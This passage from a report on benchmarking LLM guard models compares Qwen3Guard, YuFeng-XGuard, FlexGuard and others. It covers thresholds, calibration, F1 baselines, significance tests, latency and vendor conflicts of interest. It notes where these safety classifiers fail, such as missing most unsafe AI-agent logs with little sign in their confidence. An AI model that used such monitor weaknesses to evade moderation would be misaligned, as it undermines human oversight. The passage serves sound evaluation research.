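Reporting only strict mode is simple and easy to reproduce, but it can favour the new model. In *PGuard*, the best versions built on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 average 83.6 on six prompt sets, against 81.4 for Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode. *YuFeng-XGuard*, an earlier paper by the same Alibaba team, reports loose-mode scores for these sets. The two papers' strict-mode scores on the five public sets agree to within 0.2 points, so the loose-mode scores should be comparable too. On those five sets, both PGuard versions average 82.3, which is higher than Qwen3Guard-8B's 79.6 in strict mode but lower than its 83.9 in loose mode.

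The ranking on the public sets therefore depends on the mode. On S-Eval, the team's own test set, PGuard would probably stay ahead in either mode, because in the earlier paper Qwen3Guard-8B scored only 72.7 on S-Eval prompts in loose mode.

Sometimes readers have to infer the mode. Pham and colleagues say they mapped other label sets to safe and unsafe, but they don't say in the main text how they mapped "controversial". They report 74.7 on ToxicChat and 78.8 on OpenAI Moderation for the smallest Qwen3Guard. For that model, Qwen reports 77.7 and 77.6 in loose mode and 65.1 and 66.5 in strict mode, so Pham and colleagues probably used something close to loose mode.

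### When only the new model's threshold is tuned

The same issue arises with models that output a number, but they have many more possible settings. For example, YuFeng-XGuard's test setup uses a threshold of 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses, but its description doesn't include a reason for the difference.

Given the F1 calculation above, the threshold of 0.8 is a little surprising. If a model's scores are accurate probabilities, flagging another item raises F1 only when that item's score is more than half the current F1. The threshold that gives the highest F1 is therefore half of that F1, so the threshold can't be above 0.5. Using 0.8 suggests either that the model's response scores are too high for the labels in these tests, or that its developers wanted something other than the highest F1, such as fewer false alarms.

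YuFeng-XGuard uses one threshold for all prompts and another for all responses, so the equivalent for Qwen3Guard is one mode for each task. In YuFeng-XGuard's tables, Qwen3Guard-8B scores 78.1 on prompts and 83.6 on responses with the better fixed mode for each. YuFeng-XGuard-8B scores higher on both, at 82.8 and 85.7. Differences in how the two models' settings were treated don't explain that lead, unless YuFeng-XGuard's developers chose its thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 by looking at the test scores.

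PGuard has far more settings. Its developers used held-out validation data to calibrate separate thresholds for prompts and responses in each of 29 harm categories. Across all versions, the thresholds range from 10% to 99%. One version flags a text prompt as a threat at a probability of 10%, but as dangerous-weapons content only at 74%. The developers kept Qwen3Guard in strict mode and most other baselines at their default settings. They also calibrated two baselines that had no official settings.

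Tuning thresholds on held-out data is good practice, and an operator would tune both models being compared. If only one is tuned, the results combine the effect of tuning with the difference between the models. The benefit of tuning depends on how closely the validation data resembles the test data.

Using the same threshold for every model doesn't solve this. Mistral used 0.5 for both Shieldstral and ShieldGemma, but a score of 0.5 from one model may correspond to much stricter rules than the same score from the other.

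### Tuning every model

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) went further towards treating models equally. The researchers, from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the technology company ByteDance, built a guard model, also called FlexGuard, that scores each text's risk from 0 to 100. They also built FlexBench, a benchmark of 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses from public test sets. Human annotators sorted these items into five levels (benign, low, moderate, high and extreme), starting from labels suggested by a language model.

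The researchers then scored every guard model against three sets of labels. With strict labels, everything above benign is unsafe. With moderate labels, everything above low risk is unsafe, and with loose labels, only high-risk and extreme-risk items are unsafe. These terms describe the labels, not Qwen3Guard's modes. For each set, they chose every open baseline's threshold on separate validation items.

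The table shows some of the resulting F1 scores. The last row is a new calculation of the score for a program that flags everything. It assumes the paper's proportions, in which half the items are benign and the other four levels are equally common.

| Guard model | Prompts, strict | Prompts, moderate | Prompts, loose | Responses, strict | Responses, moderate | Responses, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
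| FlexGuard, tuned | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, tuned | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| WildGuard-7B, tuned | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 74.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, tuned | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 | 66.7 | 70.5 | 69.7 |
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

FlexGuard beats Qwen3Guard-8B by one point on prompts with strict labels and by 11 with loose ones. From strict to loose labels, Qwen3Guard drops by 16 points and FlexGuard by six. Some of Qwen3Guard's drop occurs because the share of unsafe items falls from 50% to 25%. That change alone would lower the F1 of a model that always caught 90% of unsafe items and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones from 90.0 to 81.8. But both models were tested on the same items, so the change can't explain why Qwen3Guard drops more than FlexGuard.

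FlexGuard had a further advantage because its training scores followed severity rules with the same five levels. The published formula for the baselines' scores uses only the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", so it leaves out "controversial", the label Qwen3Guard's developers added for borderline cases. A tester could instead count a controversial label as half unsafe, or try several weights on the validation data.

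The tuning of two baselines also seems to have gone wrong. WildGuard's scores on responses with strict and moderate labels are exactly what a program that flags everything would get, and so are two of Llama Guard's scores. WildGuard's loose-label threshold would have beaten the 54.5 it got with the moderate labels, because any threshold that scores 74.6 with the loose labels must score at least 56.8 with the moderate ones. One possible cause is a validation set with a larger share of unsafe responses than the test set, which would make flagging everything look better than it is.

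Giving every model the same tuning procedure is therefore not enough. The tester should also report each baseline at its default setting, as Ding and colleagues did in a separate table, and investigate any model that tuning makes worse.

FlexGuard's default thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 come from its severity rules. Tuning them raised its average from 80.3 to 81.8 on prompts and from 78.7 to 80.3 on responses. These gains of about 1.5 points are larger than many of the leads that guard-model papers report.

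On the ordinary public test sets, Ding and colleagues tuned only FlexGuard, using validation data where a dataset had any, and left the baselines on their default labels. Even so, FlexGuard barely beats Qwen3Guard-8B in loose mode on prompts, where the scores in the table average 84.2 and 84.0, and ties with it on responses, where both average 87.6. The paper reports a response average of 88.3 for FlexGuard, which doesn't match the six scores in its row.

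Changing a threshold also can't fully replace changing the policy. A model trained on safe and unsafe labels learns how likely a text is to break the rules, not how serious the violation would be. Even a mild insult may be almost certain to break a rule. Raising the model's threshold stops it from flagging the texts it scored as least likely to break the rules, and some of those may be serious violations. When Ding and colleagues trained FlexGuard's underlying model on binary labels alone and tuned its threshold in the same way, it averaged 64.3 on prompts, compared with 81.8 for the full FlexGuard.

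### Calibration

A guard model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error. The tester groups predictions by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages those differences, weighted by group size. A model that is always 97% confident but right only 80% of the time has an error of 17 points.

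*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, from October 2024, measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 public datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on prompts, at 14.4 points, and MD-Judge, which judges only responses, had the lowest on responses, at 11.4 points. Several models gave most of their labels with more than 90% confidence, whether or not the labels were correct.

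The errors varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 12.0 on Aegis and 33.8 on OpenAI Moderation, while Llama Guard 3's was 33.4 on Aegis and 13.9 on OpenAI Moderation. This looks a lot like policy mismatch, since a model that confidently applies its own rules will seem overconfident on a test set that uses different rules. WildGuard's error on responses also ranged from 9.2 to 37.3 depending on which chatbot wrote them, though some of these samples were small. A threshold that suits one dataset or chatbot may therefore be wrong for another.

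The researchers also tried to correct the scores without retraining the models. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, which makes extreme scores more moderate. With a constant chosen on XSTest, it lowered WildGuard's average error on prompts from 14.4 to 14.0. For a model with two labels, temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the items or which ones score above 0.5, so it can make the scores easier to interpret but doesn't make the model better at telling safe from unsafe.

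Contextual calibration gives the model an empty input and treats any preference for one label as a bias to remove. For WildGuard, this raised the average error on prompts from 14.4 to 24.1. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe. The correction divides each label's probability by its value for the blank prompt, which multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.005. WildGuard's error then fell almost to zero on SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is harmful, but rose to 58.7 on OpenAI Moderation. With two labels, contextual calibration amounts to choosing a new threshold, so it needs the same checks on separate data as any other threshold.

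Newer results for Qwen3Guard are better on familiar tests. Pham and colleagues found errors of 2.1 to 9.3 points for the smallest model on eight standard prompt and response tests. On three tests with unfamiliar kinds of input, errors were 39.5 to 49.2 points for the smallest model and 15.4 to 37.6 for the 4B model. One of these tests uses logs of actions by AI agents, and the other two supply their own policies. On the agent logs, the smallest model's F1 was only 9.8, so it missed the vast majority of unsafe cases, with little sign of this in its confidence.

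F1 doesn't measure calibration. Pham and colleagues trained one version of their own guard model with a penalty for misplaced confidence and another without it. On the agent logs, the two had nearly the same F1 (66.4 and 66.0), but their calibration errors were 7.9 and 26.4 points. Calibration matters to an operator who blocks confident cases automatically and sends uncertain ones to human reviewers.

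### Comparing models across thresholds

A tester can compare models without choosing a single threshold by plotting a precision-recall curve for each one. The tester moves the threshold from high to low, calculates precision and recall at each step, and plots the results. If one model's curve is higher throughout, that model is better on this test set at any level of recall. If the curves cross, the better model depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept.

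Qwen3Guard's written labels give only two points on such a curve, one for each mode. A tester who runs the model can obtain a full curve from the probabilities of its three labels. These probabilities may not be available for closed models, which is why Pham and colleagues could not calculate calibration errors for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model with one fixed output can still be plotted as a single point, so readers can see whether it lies above or below another model's curve.

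Operators who need one number can compare recall at a fixed false-positive rate (the share of safe items that a model wrongly flags). The tester sets each model's threshold so that it flags, say, 1% of safe validation items, then measures the share of unsafe test items it catches. For example, a hypothetical guard model might catch 80% of unsafe prompts while flagging 5% of safe ones, and 60% while flagging 1%. A rival that catches 70% while flagging 1% is better at the same false-positive rate, even though its recall is lower than the first model's 80%.

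Published comparisons often compare models at quite different false-positive rates. PGuard's developers ran several guard models on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that they treated as harmless. Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode flagged 13.0% of the prompts, WildGuard flagged 5.5%, and the two best 9-billion-parameter versions of PGuard flagged about 7%. Some of those flags may have been correct, since real users send harmful prompts. But an operator who could accept flags on only 7% of these prompts would not run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, and the paper does not report a loose-mode figure.

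This method needs many safe items. ToxicChat has about 2,500 safe prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate means about 25 false alarms. The XSTest responses include only 368 harmless ones, so the same rate means fewer than four. For test sets without safe items, such as SimpleSafetyTests, the tester has to set the threshold on other data. The tester should always report the false-positive rate on the test set itself, because a threshold that flags 1% of safe validation items may flag 3% of safe test items.

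## Computing scores and testing whether a difference is real

Fixing each model's mode or threshold gives a yes-or-no answer for every test item. The tester then computes scores from these answers. The choice of score and averaging method can still change the ranking, and many small leads could be due to chance.

### The score for flagging everything

A program that flags every item has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the prevalence, *p*. Its F1 is therefore 2*p*/(1 + *p*). This is 67% on a half-unsafe test set and 100% on a set with no safe items, such as SimpleSafetyTests.

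The third column of this table is calculated here from the shares of unsafe items given earlier. The other scores come from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, and the last column shows the lowest score of any model in that report.

| Test set | Share unsafe | Flagging everything | Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 13% | 23 | 68.9 | 82.8 | 51.3 |
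| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 47 | 68.8 | 81.3 | 66.5 |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | 44–46% | 61–63 | 88.9 | 85.6 | 54.2 |
| Aegis | 65% | 79 | 91.4 | 76.0 | 67.8 |
| HarmBench, prompts | 100% | 100 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 57.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 100 | 99.5 | 97.4 | 83.7 |
| WildGuardTest, responses | 17% | 29 | 78.9 | 77.3 | 49.9 |
| XSTest, responses | 17% | 30 | 92.1 | 93.7 | 63.4 |
| HarmBench, responses | 45% | 62 | 87.2 | 86.5 | 60.4 |
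| SafeRLHF | 50% | 67 | 70.5 | 64.2 | 42.5 |
| BeaverTails | 57% | 73 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 62.4 |

An F1 of 76 on Aegis is lower than the 79 a program would get by flagging everything. Both Llama Guards, both ShieldGemmas and all three sizes of Qwen3Guard in loose mode score below 79 there. On SafeRLHF, only the two larger Qwen3Guard models in strict mode clearly beat flagging everything. Across the six prompt sets in the table, flagging everything averages between 68 and 69, while the two ShieldGemma models average about 70.

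These models can still be useful. Suppose a model catches half the unsafe items in a balanced set and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. Its F1 is 65.8, slightly lower than for flagging everything, but no operator would choose to block every message instead. The score is low because F1 penalises missed items heavily when unsafe items are common.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on guard models for images, includes a test where comparing F1 alone would lead a reader to pick the wrong model. The small general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL-3B has an F1 of 65.9 and an accuracy of 50.0%, almost exactly what flagging everything would get on a balanced set. The 72-billion-parameter version has a lower F1, 61.7, but a higher accuracy, 66.2%.

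On test sets with no safe items, such as SimpleSafetyTests, precision is always 100%, so F1 depends only on recall. A model that misses 10% of the prompts scores 94.7. All 16 SimpleSafetyTests scores in *YuFeng-XGuard* are between 95.7 and 100. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of public AI-testing bodies, calls tests "saturated" when they no longer separate the best models. SimpleSafetyTests is still useful for checking a test setup, but it adds little to a ranking.

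Accuracy has a similar weakness. In Young's study, 935 of the 1,445 prompts are harmful, so flagging every prompt would give 64.7% accuracy, higher than seven of the ten guard models. Young found that smaller models beat larger ones from the same family, with Llama Guard 3 1B at 59.9% and the 8B version at 48.4%. But the 1B model flags far more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts, which raises its accuracy when about two-thirds of the prompts are harmful. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts, so a program that flags everything scores 50%. On that measure, the gap between the two Llama Guard models shrinks from 11.5 points to 1.3 (calculated for this report).

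### When harm is rare

Prevalence can also change which of two models looks better. This table compares three invented guard models, first on a balanced test set and then on 10,000 messages of realistic traffic, 100 of which are unsafe.

| Recall | False-positive rate | F1, balanced set | Unsafe messages caught | False alarms | F1, 1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 92.3 | 90 | 495 | 26.3 |
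| 94% | 5% | 94.5 | 94 | 495 | 27.3 |
| 90% | 1% | 94.2 | 90 | 99 | 62.3 |

The first model's F1 drops from 92 to 26. The second model ranks slightly above the third on the balanced set. In real traffic, it catches four more unsafe messages than the third but raises 396 more false alarms.

Young's figures give a rough version of this calculation for real models. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 82.0% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 8.8% of harmless ones, while WildGuard caught 78.0% and wrongly flagged 8.2%. If those rates held for the same 10,000 messages, Qwen3Guard would catch 82 unsafe messages with about 870 false alarms, and WildGuard would catch 78 with about 810.

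A tester should therefore publish recall and the false-positive rate for each test set. An operator can then estimate precision at any prevalence by multiplying recall by the unsafe share of traffic, multiplying the false-positive rate by the safe share, and dividing the first product by the sum of the two.

Some developers already do this. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model for Taiwan, reports false-positive rates because its developers found in live use that false alarms annoy users and raise maintenance costs. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark paper that shares its name with the PolyGuard model, reports recall, false-positive rate and F1 together.

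### One test set can decide an average

YuFeng-XGuard-8B's average F1 on the ten prompt sets in *YuFeng-XGuard* is 3.4 points higher than that of PolyGuard, the best competing model. The last column, calculated for this report, shows how much each set contributes to that lead.

| Prompt set | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | PolyGuard | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench (over-refusal) | 41.9 | 10.3 | +3.16 |
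| S-Eval | 92.5 | 86.3 | +0.62 |
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 68.8 | +0.23 |
| XSTest | 94.4 | 92.2 | +0.22 |
| Aegis | 89.6 | 89.6 | 0.00 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.00 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.4 | 86.6 | −0.02 |
| WildGuardTest | 86.6 | 87.6 | −0.10 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 72.3 | 75.5 | −0.32 |
| SORRY-Bench | 93.2 | 97.2 | −0.40 |

OR-Bench, the set of harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals, accounts for 3.2 points of the 3.4-point difference. Each model scores higher on four sets and they tie on two, so the median difference is zero. Some of YuFeng-XGuard's developers helped make S-Eval. Without that set and OR-Bench, PolyGuard leads 87.2 to 86.7.

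The OR-Bench result may still reflect a real strength. The set must contain some unsafe prompts, because otherwise every model's F1 would be zero, but the very low scores suggest that there are few. If 3% of the prompts are unsafe and both models catch 90% of those, PolyGuard would have to flag about 48% of the harmless prompts to score 10.3, while YuFeng-XGuard would flag about 7%. That difference would matter a great deal to an operator whose users ask innocent questions about drugs or weapons. Publishing the actual false-positive rates would show whether the strength is real.

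XSTest also includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but YuFeng-XGuard leads PolyGuard by only 2.2 points on it. WildGuard has the highest XSTest score, 94.8, but scores just 9.2 on OR-Bench. The skill OR-Bench measures may be fairly specific to that set, or XSTest may have too many unsafe prompts for false alarms to affect its F1 much.

Including OR-Bench is fine, but readers can draw the wrong conclusion from the average. "Better at leaving harmless prompts alone, and about level with PolyGuard elsewhere" describes the ten scores much better than "3.4 points better at classifying prompts".

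Averaging by item instead of by test set doesn't solve the problem. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a guard model from Xiamen University, weights each F1 score by the number of items in the set. On prompts, it reports 83.7 for Qwen3Guard-8B in loose mode, 80.2 for YuFeng-XGuard-8B and 76.5 for Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode. The first two are in the opposite order in YuFeng-XGuard's own tests, which also used different sets.

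The seven-point gap between Qwen3Guard's two modes comes almost entirely from weighting the scores by test-set size. Qwen's published scores on the six prompt sets in the first table have weighted averages of 83.5 in loose mode and 76.5 in strict mode, very close to the figures from Liu and colleagues. The unweighted averages are 86.9 and 86.3. Loose mode does better on only two sets, ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, but they contain about 65% of the items. The tester has to publish the separate scores whichever average goes in the headline, because having more prompts doesn't make a test set more relevant to an operator.

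### Confidence intervals and paired tests

A test set is a sample of the prompts its makers could have collected, and another sample would have given somewhat different scores. The tables in the Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard reports give single scores without indicating this uncertainty.

Young used a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in each model's accuracy. The method draws 1,445 results at random from a model's 1,445 results, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the accuracy of the drawn results, repeats this 10,000 times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the accuracies. The range was 83.4% to 87.1% for Qwen3Guard-8B, which had an accuracy of 85.3%, and 80.8% to 84.8% for WildGuard, which had an accuracy of 82.8%.

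Both models labelled the same prompts, and a prompt that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A paired comparison removes this shared difficulty, so it can detect a real difference even when the two intervals overlap, as they do here. McNemar's test, which Young also used, uses only the items on which the models disagree. If the models are equally accurate, each should be right on about half of these items. The test counts how many each model got right, squares the difference between the two counts, divides by their sum, and converts the result to a *p*-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the models were equally accurate.

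Young found that Qwen3Guard-8B beat every other model with *p* below 0.001. Its lead over WildGuard is about 36 prompts, and for a lead that small to reach this *p*-value, the two models can have disagreed on at most about 120 of the 1,445 prompts. The paper's results table doesn't include the number of disagreements, which readers would need to repeat the test.

In a hypothetical case like those guard-model papers often report, two models label the same 1,725 prompts and disagree on 120. Model A is right on 67 of these and model B on 53, so A's accuracy is 14 prompts, or 0.8 points, higher. McNemar's statistic is 14² divided by 120, or 1.63, which gives a *p* of about 0.2. This means two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.4 to 2.1 points. With 120 disagreements, A would need to be right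 on at least 71, a lead of 1.3 points, for *p* to fall below 0.05.

A *p*-value of 0.2 may only mean that the test set is too small to detect a difference, so it doesn't show that the models are equally good. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of routing decisions in twelve languages, includes a formula for the smallest detectable difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at a significance level of 1%, the difference must be at least 3.42 times the square root of *d*/*n*, where *d* is the share of items on which the models disagree and *n* is the number of items.

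For the two hypothetical models, the smallest detectable difference is 2.2 points. Detecting a true difference of 0.8 points would take more than 12,000 prompts. If two models disagree on 7% of items, the smallest detectable difference is 1.7 points on ToxicChat, 4.3 on the XSTest responses, 4.8 on Aegis and 9 on SimpleSafetyTests (new calculations). *PolyRoute* applied the formula to its own leaderboard and found that 322 items couldn't separate the top five systems. It did not rank systems by language because it had only about 26 items per language.

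McNemar's test compares accuracy. For F1, the tester can use a paired bootstrap: draw a random sample of items, calculate both models' F1 on it, and record the difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms the 95% confidence interval. For an average over several test sets, each repetition draws a new sample within each set. Both methods require the models' answers to individual items, so a vendor that publishes those answers lets anyone check its claim.

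Results can look more certain than they are when test items are related, as when a set has several answers to one prompt or a tester adds a translated copy of an English set. A thousand related items carry less information than a thousand separate ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), an Anthropic paper on statistics for model tests, treats questions as a sample from a larger population and explains how to calculate uncertainty on that basis. The simplest remedy for related items is to resample whole groups instead of single items.

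Scores also vary with training, because a developer who trains the same model twice with different random starting conditions gets two slightly different models. Liu and colleagues trained their model three times at each size, and the standard deviation of the F1 on prompts was 0.7 points for the 8B version and 0.9 for the 3B version. An operator choosing between two finished models can ignore this variation, but anyone claiming that a new training method is better has to account for it. *PolyRoute* recommends several training runs before anyone claims a gain of a few points.

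### Comparing many models

Ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and a tester treated every *p*-value below 0.05 as a real difference, about two pairs would appear to differ by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which Young applied, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so *p* has to be below 0.0011. If two models disagreed on 120 of 1,725 items, the better one would need to be right on at least 78 of them, against 42 for the other, which is a lead of 2.1 percentage points.

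The number of comparisons should match the claim. A vendor that says only that its new model beats nine rivals has made nine comparisons, not 45, so its threshold is 0.0056. But if it also looked at several test sets, modes and versions before choosing which result to announce, those comparisons count too.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) replaces the separate tests with one statistical model of all the scores, which accounts for some questions being harder than others for every language model. In an example with six open models and 1,497 shared questions, claims that one model ranked above another held up only when the analysis both paired the models' scores by question and corrected for the number of comparisons.

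### Guidance from NIST

In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on automated testing of language models, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It covers how to choose and run tests and how to analyze and report the results. NIST took public comments on it until the end of March. The NAAIMES guidance from July builds on the draft and recommends calculating beforehand whether a test has enough items.

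*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all the similar questions the test could have included. Generalized accuracy is more useful here. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

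At a temperature of zero, a guard model should give the same answers every time, so the hypothetical 0.8-point lead means model A really is better on those 1,725 prompts, and no test is needed. The *p*-value of 0.2 applies to other prompts of the same kind, which are what an operator cares about. A vendor can accurately write that its model "scored higher on WildGuardTest" with a lead of any size, but it needs the interval to support "detects harmful prompts better", because that claim also covers prompts outside the test.

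Keller and colleagues also show, using 22 language models and three tests, that estimating each question's difficulty with a statistical model can narrow the intervals. This method relies on more assumptions than a bootstrap. For comparing two guard models on one test set, a paired bootstrap is easier to run and explain.

All these methods measure only sampling error. Wrong labels, leaked test items and a badly formatted prompt distort the score in every resample, so a narrow interval does not rule them out.

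### Size, speed and reasoning

A guard model may have to check every message before the user sees a reply, so an operator also needs to know how long it takes and how much hardware it uses. Liu and colleagues measured both for a range of models, processing eight inputs at a time. The F1 scores in the table are their averages, weighted by the size of each set.

| Guard model | F1, prompts | F1, responses | Milliseconds per input | Tokens written |
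|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68.8 | 65.1 | 29 | 3 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B, loose | 80.7 | 78.0 | 33 | 12 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B, label only | 80.2 | 79.1 | 34 | 1 |
| RealGuard-8B | 82.8 | 81.6 | 57 | 15 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 83.7 | 79.1 | 64 | 12 |
| WildGuard-7B | 77.8 | 77.9 | 74 | 21 |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 79.9 | 81.4 | 244 | 54 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 81.0 | 81.0 | 792 | 285 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to speed. YuFeng-XGuard-8B is about as fast as a Qwen3Guard model less than a tenth its size, because its first token is the label, while Qwen3Guard generates about 12 tokens. The smaller model needs much less memory, however. Some large models also use only part of their parameters for each token. In *PolicyShiftGuard*'s tests, a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, took 119 milliseconds per item, compared with 89 milliseconds for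 one with 4 billion parameters.

GuardReasoner takes more than 12 times as long as Qwen3Guard-8B because it writes out its reasoning. If the published time is the time for a batch divided by eight, a million messages a day would take about 18 hours of processor time with Qwen3Guard-8B and 220 with GuardReasoner-8B. In that case, a single user would also wait longer than the published time, because all eight inputs have to finish. Compared with Qwen3Guard-8B in loose mode, GuardReasoner scores 1.9 points higher on responses but 2.7 points lower on prompts.

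RealGuard starts from GuardReasoner and replaces the written reasoning with a few internal steps that produce no text. It is about 14 times faster than GuardReasoner and slightly more accurate. YuFeng-XGuard can write an explanation after its label, which adds 1,159 milliseconds, but an operator needs the explanation only for cases that someone reviews. A results table should show which of these delays apply to every message.

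Whether reasoning is worth the extra time depends on the task. YuFeng-XGuard's developers trained an experimental version with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct labels. Explaining before labelling raised its F1 on multilingual prompts from 76.5 to 79.3, but its F1 on general prompts stayed at 79.8 after rounding. The developers left this version out of the release, mainly because it was slower. In *PolicyShiftGuard*'s tests, switching on "thinking" for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 raised the time per item from 89 milliseconds to more than 20 seconds. Its accuracy rose from 52.3% to 62.8% but its F1 fell from 47.4 to 31.6, so whether reasoning helped depends on which score is used.

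Times from different papers are not comparable. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026), which introduces a guard model called CoLaGuard, reports 4,408 milliseconds per query for GuardReasoner-8B and 342 for CoLaGuard. Liu and colleagues measured 792 and 59 milliseconds for the same two models. The absolute times differ more than fivefold, but in both papers GuardReasoner-8B takes about 13 times as long as CoLaGuard. A tester should therefore run all the models on the same hardware and report the batch size and input length.

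Accuracy and speed should also come from the same runs. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model from Fastino Labs with 0.3 billion parameters, which reads the text once and scores all the labels together instead of writing an answer. The paper reports up to 16 times the throughput (items processed per second) of much larger models, and an average F1 of 87.7 on five prompt sets, 1.7 points below PolyGuard.

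The GLiGuard paper's averages for PolyGuard, WildGuard and three other rivals match the scores in Qwen's report to the decimal, so they were probably copied from it. The 1.7-point gap also depends on how the paper interprets Qwen3Guard's labels. If scored in the better mode for each set, as reported by Qwen, Qwen3Guard-8B would average 91.2 on those five sets and lead GLiGuard by 3.5 points. Many operators would accept an F1 score 3.5 points lower for a model that runs 16 times faster, but they would first need to know how much of the difference comes from false alarms.

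## Conflicts of interest when a vendor tests a rival's model

A company that releases a guard model usually decides which rivals to include, which versions and settings to run, which test sets to use and which results to publish. Even if everyone involved is honest, the company has a conflict of interest, because its own model looks better when the baseline does badly. Statistical tests measure the role of chance, not the effect of these choices.

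The YuFeng-XGuard paper reports results for all ten of its prompt sets, and they show how much the choice of sets can affect a comparison. YuFeng-XGuard-8B and PolyGuard each win on four sets and tie on the other two, so either developer could publish six sets without reporting a loss. YuFeng-XGuard would lead by 81.6 to 74.5 on the six sets that favor it, while PolyGuard would lead by 89.4 to 88.0 on its own best six (new calculations from the published scores).

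### How honest testers favour their own model

Developers know their own model well and want it to work. If it scores badly on a test set, they look for a mistake, such as a broken template, and fix it. If the rival scores badly, they welcome the result and don't look for one. Each fix is legitimate, but the remaining mistakes are then mostly in the rival's results. In Young's study, the choice of template alone moved ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy by more than 20 points, so one-sided checking can shift scores by far more than the leads that papers usually report.

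Developers also tend to stop training and testing new versions of their model once one beats the rival. If training runs vary as much as those of Liu and colleagues' 8B model, the best of ten versions would score about 1.1 points above the average (calculated here, assuming a normal distribution). Part of that gain may be real, since some training runs produce better models, but the rest is luck on those particular test items. The rival doesn't get ten attempts because it is already finished.

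A vendor can also leave out poor results for ordinary reasons, such as a page limit or a sincere belief that a test set has bad labels. But people look harder for bad labels when their own model has just scored worse than a rival's.

The papers on GLiGuard, RealGuard and YuFeng-XGuard each include at least one result in which a rival's model scores higher. But these models had other strengths for their vendors to advertise, mainly speed. A vendor would probably never publish a paper about a guard model that lost on every measure.

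### When the seller also runs the benchmark

Many of the standard tests come from organisations that have their own guard models, such as the Allen Institute for AI and Nvidia. The newer FlexBench and GuardZoo were each released with a guard model from the same researchers. In all these cases, the test's labels follow the developer's own definition of unsafe content, which gives its model an advantage. That advantage can persist even when a competitor runs the test, as it did for Nvidia's NemoGuard on Aegis 2.0.

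Software companies also publish evaluations of the products they sell. In October 2026, Red Hat, which sells an AI platform, published *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* on its developer site. The article, by Cyril and two colleagues (2026), compares Red Hat's own guardrails with "Jev decision models" on safety performance, cost and latency. Readers can see the conflict from the web address, but they still depend on Red Hat's choice of tests and settings.

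A leaderboard gives its operator more control than a single paper, because the operator keeps deciding which models to list and when to retest or remove them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) distinguishes leaderboards built on public votes from those a company curates privately, such as Scale AI's. If a guard-model vendor ran a private leaderboard, outsiders could not check the labels, and the vendor could study every item its rivals got wrong.

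Access to that kind of data can raise a model's test scores substantially. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Leaderboard Illusion* by training versions of a language model with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes. Raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

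Arena, the organisation that runs Chatbot Arena, objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items scored by an AI judge, so results on it are weak evidence about rankings based on live votes. The objection is fair for Chatbot Arena, but the fixed set makes the experiment more relevant to guard models, whose benchmarks are also fixed.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

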